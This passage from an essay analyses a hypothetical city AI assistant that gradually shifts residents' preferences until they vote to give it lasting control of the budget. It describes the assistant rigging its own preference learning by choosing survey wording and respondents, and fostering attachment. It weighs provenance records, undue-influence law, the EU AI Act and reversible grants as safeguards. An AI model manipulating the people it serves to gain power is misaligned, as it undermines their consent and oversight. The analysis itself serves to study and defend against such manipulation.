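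Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested the opposite approach. Instead of making the learner's model fit people, they tried to make people's answers fit the model, without changing what people valued. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short routes. In one model of their preferences, people add up the points on each route. In another, they judge how far each move falls short of the best available one. The two models can predict different choices, since a route may collect several coins while heading away from the goal.

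| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards adding up points | Shift towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed people the relevant figure for each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to apply one of the models | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game and questioned them about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, but small | Not statistically significant |

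Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards adding up points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, intending them to consider the likely final result. Answers instead moved significantly towards judging decisions.

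The experiments were meant to improve training data, and in most cases systems that learned from the altered answers played the game well more often than systems that learned from ordinary answers. One exception was the group of participants trained to add up points, whose answers led to worse play. The groups were small, and participants knew exactly what each coin and move was worth, so the experiments cannot show how much wording affects a vote about who should run a city.

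The studies show that changes in data collection can alter what a system learns even when people's values have not changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite other research in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. They also cite an argument that collecting preference data is a form of survey design.

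Suppose 55% of residents choose the assistant when asked who would fix problems faster, and 47% do when asked who should answer for public money. An assistant that picks the question can raise the support it learns by 8 points without changing anyone's mind. The learning process is riggable because the assistant, like the child, chooses whom or what to ask.

### A record of where each preference came from

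If a firm records only that Ruth said yes, it cannot later separate her view from the conditions under which she gave it. A provenance record stores those conditions with her answer.

| Field | Invented entry for Ruth | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 December | Whether the answer came before or after a new version of the assistant |
| Exposure | Eleven months of use, 40 delegated tasks and 25 conversations about the budget | How much opportunity the assistant had to influence her |
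| Wording and options | "Should the assistant take over the budget?", yes or no | Whether the question left out an option |
| Who chose the question | The assistant | Whether the party that gains also designed the measurement |
| Who chose the person and the moment | The assistant, just after it renewed her bus pass | Whether it questioned mainly satisfied people |

The record should also cover evidence that people gave without being asked. If the learner treats each tap on "let the assistant decide" as a preference, the record should show whether that option was already ticked. If the learner infers from Ruth's past tasks that she likes to delegate, the record should show who proposed those tasks.

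Someone other than the assistant should keep these records. If the assistant could edit them, it could make its influence look like independent evidence. Even with read-only access, it would learn which kinds of exposure preceded a change of mind and which residents changed most. The records also raise a privacy problem. Gârbacea points out that systems can infer political views, health conditions and other sensitive facts from seemingly harmless preferences. The city could keep exact conversations in the existing log and give the learning system only broad categories of exposure.

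Gârbacea argues that users should be able to view, correct and delete the preferences a system has learned about them. This would help if the assistant had misread Ruth, but less if it had changed her, because in December she would confirm the entry "prefers to leave budgets to experts". Showing her the January entry beside it, along with what she had been exposed to in between, would at least let her see that something had changed.

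Even an accurate record of exposure doesn't show how much the assistant influenced each resident. Twenty-five conversations may have left one resident unmoved and completely changed another, and a resident with no recorded exposure may have heard the assistant's arguments from a neighbour. The learner can still use the record to decide where to be careful.

### Leaving out influenced answers

The simplest use of these records is to exclude every answer the assistant may have influenced. For the budget question, this would leave only the holdout group's 49%.

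A less drastic option is to count users' answers for less. Suppose 100,000 users and all 1,000 members of the holdout group have answered.

| Weight of each user's answer | Support the next version learns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% |
| 0.1 | 60.8% |
| 0.01 | 55.5% |
| 0.001 | 50.2% |
| 0 | 49.0% |

There are so many users that the learned majority still favours the handover even when each user counts a thousandth as much as a member of the holdout group. Any weight above zero also leaves the process riggable, because the assistant can still increase learned support by influencing users. Down-weighting reduces how much the assistant gains from this influence, which may be enough if influencing people has significant downsides for the assistant.

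The firm could instead keep the users' answers and subtract the estimated 13-point effect. But if half of the assistant's effect had reached the holdout group, the corrected figure would be 36% instead of 49%. The firm also couldn't tell from a single citywide correction what Ruth would have wanted.

Excluding users discards what they have learned. Suppose 5 of the 13 points came from accurate repair times that the holdout group never heard about. If the holdout group had learned the same facts and reacted the same way, its support would have been 54%, a majority. Adding only those facts would still be unfair, because residents who deliberated with balanced information ended the year at 45%. A better remedy is to give some of the holdout group full information from an independent source and ask them again.

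Only users can report how the assistant handles a complaint at midnight, or whether it works for someone who cannot read the council's forms, so a learner that ignored their reports would have little information about how to do its job. The remaining data would also be sparse. If the 1,000 members of the holdout group are spread evenly over 50 districts, each district has 20, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The firm might then fall back on older data, which brings back the problem of frozen values.

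These losses are a reason to decide separately for each kind of question. The assistant can learn about bus routes, opening hours and most everyday needs from its users, because it gains little by changing their answers. For questions about the assistant's own authority, the city can have an independent body collect answers from people who have had little exposure to it, on fixed dates and in wording the assistant did not choose. Gârbacea makes a related distinction: she thinks systems can clearly adapt style, tone and format to each person, but value-laden topics need safeguards. Tone also needs safeguards if it affects attachment, since an assistant that learns from ratings how warmly to speak to Ruth may also be learning how to make her want to keep it.

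## Judging consent given under an AI system's influence

Suppose the ballot matches the December survey, and 62% of voters give the assistant lasting authority over the budget. The city has to decide whether it may treat this result as consent, even though it cannot tell which voters said yes because of the assistant's influence.

### What valid consent requires

In medicine, a patient's consent is valid if she has the capacity to decide, receives the relevant information, understands it and agrees voluntarily. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp explained voluntariness as freedom from controlling influence. On their account, coercion always controls a person and rational persuasion never does. Manipulation can alter a person's options, information or mental processes, and it controls her if she cannot easily resist it. Consent requires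 only substantial freedom from such control, since nobody is entirely free of influence.

The city could satisfy the conditions of capacity, information and understanding. The voters are competent adults. An independent office could send every household a leaflet that lists all the options, what the firm stands to gain and how hard it would be to take the budget back. A poll could then confirm that most residents understood it. But long before the leaflet arrived, Ruth had grown used to delegating and had come to see herself as someone who leaves things to experts. Even if the leaflet corrected her beliefs about the handover, she might not have agreed to it voluntarily.

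Faden and Beauchamp's test of resistance is hard to apply to Ruth. A patient whose brother presses her to have surgery can feel the pressure and resist it. Ruth does not know during the year that her view is changing, and by December she wants the handover, so she has nothing to resist.

Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish a person's autonomous authorisation from consent that meets an institution's rules. A patient may sign a correct form without autonomously authorising the operation. Similarly, the vote could follow every election rule and still leave it unclear whether residents authorised the handover. The city therefore needs a rule for when to stop relying on consent that meets the formal requirements. Courts have long had such a rule for private transactions.

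### Undue influence in the courts

English courts can set aside a gift or contract obtained through undue influence. In 2001, the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided eight appeals in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)*, usually cited as *Etridge (No 2)*. The appeals concerned wives who said their husbands' undue influence had led them to put up their homes as security for debts owed by the husbands or the husbands' companies. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) lists the case among the most prominent on the subject.

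Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, wrote that courts ask "how the intention was produced", a phrase that goes back to 1807. The court can accept that a wife intended to sign and still ask what led her to intend it. Threats are one improper cause, but undue influence can also occur without overt persuasion, as when someone trusted to look after a person's affairs abuses that trust by putting his own interests first. An examiner therefore can't rule out undue influence just because the city's records contain no pushy messages.

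Whoever alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. According to the House of Lords, two facts together will usually shift the burden of producing evidence to the other side:

- The person who complains trusted the other party with her financial affairs, or the other party had gained ascendancy over her.
- The transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it.

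If the other party then offers no satisfactory explanation, the court can infer undue influence. Because the transaction must call for an explanation, courts don't suspect every Christmas present a child gives a parent. The more a transaction disadvantages the vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation has to be. For some relationships, including doctor and patient, courts presume influence without proof of actual trust, but the transaction must still call for an explanation.

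In the city, a year of daily reliance on the assistant would be good evidence that residents trust it. Whether their vote calls for an explanation depends on what it grants. Good service is an ordinary reason to let the assistant run the budget for a year, but a much weaker reason to give up the power to take the budget back. If the city adopted the courts' approach, a lasting handover would therefore shift to the firm the burden of showing how residents came to support it. This would be useful because the firm knows how it trained the assistant, what instructions it gave and how it chose between versions.

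The firm might cite residents' independent advice as evidence that they consented freely. The House of Lords held that the weight of such evidence depends on the circumstances, because a person can fully understand a large gift and still make it under someone's influence. Lord Nicholls relied on a 1911 judgment which held that the adviser must be free of any taint from the relationship and must make the consequences clear. The adviser has no veto, so a competent adult then decides for herself, even if the decision is financially unwise.

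Banks posed a further problem because they cannot see what happens inside a marriage. The House of Lords set out steps for them to follow whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts. The bank writes to her directly, asks her to choose a solicitor and sends the solicitor the financial details. The solicitor meets her without her husband, explains what she could lose, tells her that the decision is hers alone and asks whether she wants to proceed. The court did not require banks to find out whether the husband had misused his influence, which it thought would be intrusive, inconclusive and expensive. Lord Bingham accepted that some risk of pressure would remain.

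Like the bank, the council will act on residents' consent and knows that the assistant has a stake in whether they give it. The council could offer every resident advice away from the assistant, which would take far less work than examining each person's preferences.

Other parts of the doctrine are harder to apply to an AI adviser. In law, undue influence means that someone has misused their influence. If the assistant picked up its habits from residents' ratings, perhaps nobody did, although a court might hold the firm accountable for profiting from those habits. The doctrine also deals with private transactions, in which one person describes one relationship. On the earlier figures, there is a 21% chance that the assistant caused a randomly chosen supporter's support. Most supporters therefore could not individually show that the assistant probably decided their votes, even if it decided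 the result.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

European Union law has a rule specifically about manipulation by AI systems, and it applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. It is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and it has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* that the ban covers a case only if it meets four conditions:

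1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
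4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission interprets the ban narrowly, partly because the fines are so large. Its guidelines are not binding, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice gives the authoritative interpretation.

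The city's assistant might meet the condition on techniques without lying. The European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include drawing attention to some content so that people do not notice other content. This could describe an assistant that talks about the council's delays and never mentions the option in which the council keeps the final say. The ban also covers manipulation that a system learned from its training data or by gaming human feedback, whatever the provider intended. It excludes incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions.

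The condition on distortion could also be met. The Commission considers a decision informed only if people understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. It also points to consumer cases in which accurate information was misleading because of how a trader presented it. A regulator would need evidence that residents would otherwise have decided differently, and the city's holdout group provides some.

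The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as influence that may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but explains the system's objectives, provides accurate and relevant information, and helps people evaluate it. An assistant that openly published its case for running the budget would probably qualify, but it probably would not if it kept the easy requests for itself while residents assumed their experience was a fair sample.

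The main obstacle is the requirement of significant harm. AI applications that are not reasonably likely to cause such harm are in principle outside the ban, as DLA Piper (2025) notes in a summary of the guidelines. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main kinds. It accepts that broader harm to society can compound these, but it does not separately list the loss of a say in public decisions. If the assistant manages the budget well and residents are content, it is hard to point to a significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that profiling people for political targeting could likewise affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm.

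The ban would probably not cover a preference that changed slowly and led only to a competently run handover, unless the Court of Justice treated the loss of self-government as a harm in itself. The European Commission treats lasting or irreversible harm as typically significant and takes cumulative effects into account, and both points seem to fit a slow change that ends in a lasting handover. But they help to decide how serious a harm is, and the ban first requires a harm of a kind it covers. It might apply if the assistant wasted public money or made residents emotionally dependent on it.

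The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if their intended use is to influence how people vote in elections or referendums. This category does not require proof of harm, but the firm could say it built the assistant for errands. The obligations for these systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

Enforcement offers little guidance so far, because no fine or decision under Article 5(1)(a) was publicly known by early December 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act on 29 August 2026, about the safety and security of general-purpose models, their training data and copyright. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, so the city's case could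 go to them if the firm had built its assistant on another company's model.

Regulators moved faster on non-consensual AI-generated sexual images, a harm that is easier to see than a gradual change in preferences. An image can be evidence on its own, but a regulator can recognise such a change only by comparing preferences with a baseline. A ban on AI systems that generate these images began to apply on 2 December 2026. The same day, the Commission used its powers under a separate law on online services to ask Google, Apple and Meta about the spread of "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

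### Agreeing to influence beforehand or afterwards

Influence that would otherwise be manipulative may be acceptable if the person agreed to it. The European Commission gives the example of a language course that uses subliminal techniques. The course is not manipulative if it operates openly and learners freely choose to take part.

However, agreement covers only what the person agreed to. Ruth signed up for help with bus passes and school forms. A line about "personalised suggestions" in the terms of service would not cover a year of influence on her view of city government. The EU's ban on non-consensual sexual images sets a much stricter standard for consent, which William Fry describes as freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. To meet a similar standard, the assistant would have to tell Ruth that it was trying to influence her view of the budget, how and for whose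 benefit, and how she could stop it. Ruth cannot give informed consent to a method that works only if she doesn't know about it, even if the firm objects that telling her would stop the method from working.

People sometimes consent in advance to treatment that they expect to resist later. In a "Ulysses contract", a psychiatric patient asks doctors to treat her during a future episode even if she then refuses. Alice made a similar request when she asked her assistant to ignore her later wishes for unhealthy food. Such agreements make most sense when a person can foresee a specific, temporary change in her judgement. In January, Ruth could not have foreseen how the assistant would change her. If she had given it permission in advance to improve her values, she would have left it to decide what counted as an improvement.

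Advance agreement could be more useful for setting rules. Before launch, residents could have decided how long the assistant must stay silent before a vote on its own powers and what evidence the firm must hand over. Voters in December would have to follow that procedure but could still judge the council differently than residents did in January. These rules would have particular authority because the assistant had not yet influenced the people who made them.

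Residents might also ratify the handover afterwards. Suppose 80% say, after a year of the assistant's budgets, that they are glad they agreed. Courts have had to decide when later acceptance should count. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman gave almost all her property to the head of a religious sisterhood she had joined. After leaving, she waited about six years before suing to recover part of it. The judges thought she had made the gifts under undue influence, but most of them ruled against her because she had let the gifts stand for so long after the influence ended.

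On that reasoning, the 80% would count for little if residents still talked to the assistant every day, because it would still be influencing them. Ratification would mean more if they had spent some months without its influence, had seen the record of how it gained their support, and could still take the budget back. If they could not take it back, they might approve of the handover partly because it was irreversible.

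### A majority that depends on the assistant

Support for the handover is 62% among users and 49% in the holdout group, so the assistant may have created the majority. If sampling error in the 49% were the only uncertainty, and the city had no other information, there would be roughly a one in four chance that a majority would have supported the handover without the assistant.

Some of the assistant's influence, such as supplying accurate repair times, may also have been acceptable. The 62% majority is 12 points above half, so it depends on improper influence only if that influence added more than 12 points. How likely this is depends on how much the assistant also affected the holdout group.

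| Share of the effect that reached the holdout group | Assistant's full effect | Improper share needed to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 points | More than 92% |
| A quarter | 17.3 points | More than 69% |
| Half | 26 points | More than 46% |

If none of the assistant's effect reached the holdout group, nearly all of its influence would have to be improper before the city could say that engineered preferences decided the vote. If half of the effect reached that group, less than half of the influence would need to be improper. The city therefore has to estimate how much influence spread between neighbours and also judge the assistant's methods.

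Residents cannot settle which methods were improper by another majority vote, because the assistant may have influenced their views on that too. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes the same circularity in proposals to give AI systems the combined values of society. Someone can change the combined result by changing people's values, who counts as a member of society, or how designers measure the values or add them up. Baum calls all of this manipulation but does not regard all of it as bad, since teaching ethics also changes people's values. Telling good manipulation from bad therefore requires a standard that does not come from the same combined values.

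This gives the city another reason to set its standard in advance or leave the judgement to a court. Investigators should also check whether the assistant helped decide who could vote or how the ballot question was worded.

### Whether to set the vote aside

The case for setting the vote aside is that the party that gained from the result may have produced it by means residents did not know about. But about 49 of every 62 supporters would have supported the handover anyway, and the city would be overriding them along with the other 13. The principle that a wife may make an unwise bargain for her own reasons applies to these supporters too, since they are adults. Election campaigns also change votes. If influence alone were enough to cancel a result, losers could challenge almost any vote, and officials could cancel the ones they disliked.

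British election law has a narrower test. Under the Representation of the People Act 1983, a court can void a candidate's election if corrupt or illegal practices on the candidate's behalf were so widespread that they may reasonably be supposed to have affected the result. Nobody has to show which voters changed their minds. The city could adopt a similar rule and set the vote aside only if the assistant had used methods that the city's standard rules out and those methods could plausibly have accounted for the 12 points.

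If the city sets the vote aside, officials do not have to decide for residents, because the city can hold another vote. But a city that kept holding votes until it got the answer it wanted would also override residents, so it should fix the number of votes in advance.

The case for a delay is also stronger the longer the handover would last. Let p be the probability that the majority depended on improper influence, and N the number of years before residents could take the budget back. Suppose the city can delay the handover for one year and hold a fair second vote. If the first result was sound, residents lose one year of a handover they wanted, whereas going ahead on an unsound result leaves them with N years of one they did not want. If each of those years is equally bad, the delay is better when pN > 1 − p, or p > 1/(N + 1).

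| Years before residents could take the budget back | Delay is better if the probability of improper influence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 20 | About 5% |

Even a modest suspicion that improper influence had decided the result would justify a second vote on a 20-year handover. For a one-year handover, the city would need to think this more likely than not. The city can therefore avoid much of the conflict over setting the vote aside by limiting what a single vote can give away.

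### Safeguards for a grant of authority

| Safeguard | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible grant | The city can correct a mistake at any time | Residents may never want to use their right to reverse it |
| Expiry date | The budget returns to the council unless residents act | The assistant can influence the renewal vote |
| Waiting period | Temporary effects fade before the decision | Lasting effects remain |
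| Second vote | Residents can decide again under fairer conditions | It repeats the same error if conditions stay the same |

A right to take the budget back is of little use if the council has dismissed its accountants. The council would have to keep enough staff, records and skills to resume the work, which costs money. The residents who hold the right must also be willing to use it, and the assistant could keep influencing them. The city could reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor suspend the grant on stated grounds.

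An expiry date takes effect even if no one notices that something is wrong. But after a long term, the assistant would have influenced residents for several more years, and a council that had not run a budget in that time might look like a poor alternative. A short first term limits both problems. The city should also keep a holdout group until the renewal vote so that it can compare the two groups again.

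A waiting period works only if the assistant stops discussing its own authority during that time. If the 13-point effect faded at the same rate as the effects of single persuasive conversations, support would be about 54% after one month and 51% after ten, so even a long wait might leave a narrow majority in place. The effects of habit and attachment could fade more slowly.

A second vote is most informative if it changes the conditions that made the first one doubtful. The assistant would stay silent about the budget before the vote, residents would have independent advice, and the ballot would include the option of leaving the final say with the council. Requiring a majority in both votes would favour the council, because the handover would have to win twice. That seems reasonable for a lasting transfer of power but excessive for a trial that the city can end at any time.

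The city could combine these safeguards by treating the December result as permission for a one-year trial on part of the budget. The council would keep the final say and enough staff to take back control, and the trial would end unless residents renewed it in a second vote under fairer conditions. Supporters of the handover would get most of what they voted for, and the city would not have to decide which of them the assistant had won over.

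A permanent handover would also bind the 38% who voted against it, people who move to the city later and children too young to vote. That weakens the objection that competent adults should be free to make the handover permanent, and it makes the comparison with a wife who risks her own share of a home imperfect. The city can let today's voters take a risk with their own budget and still refuse to let them remove everyone else's power to reverse the handover.
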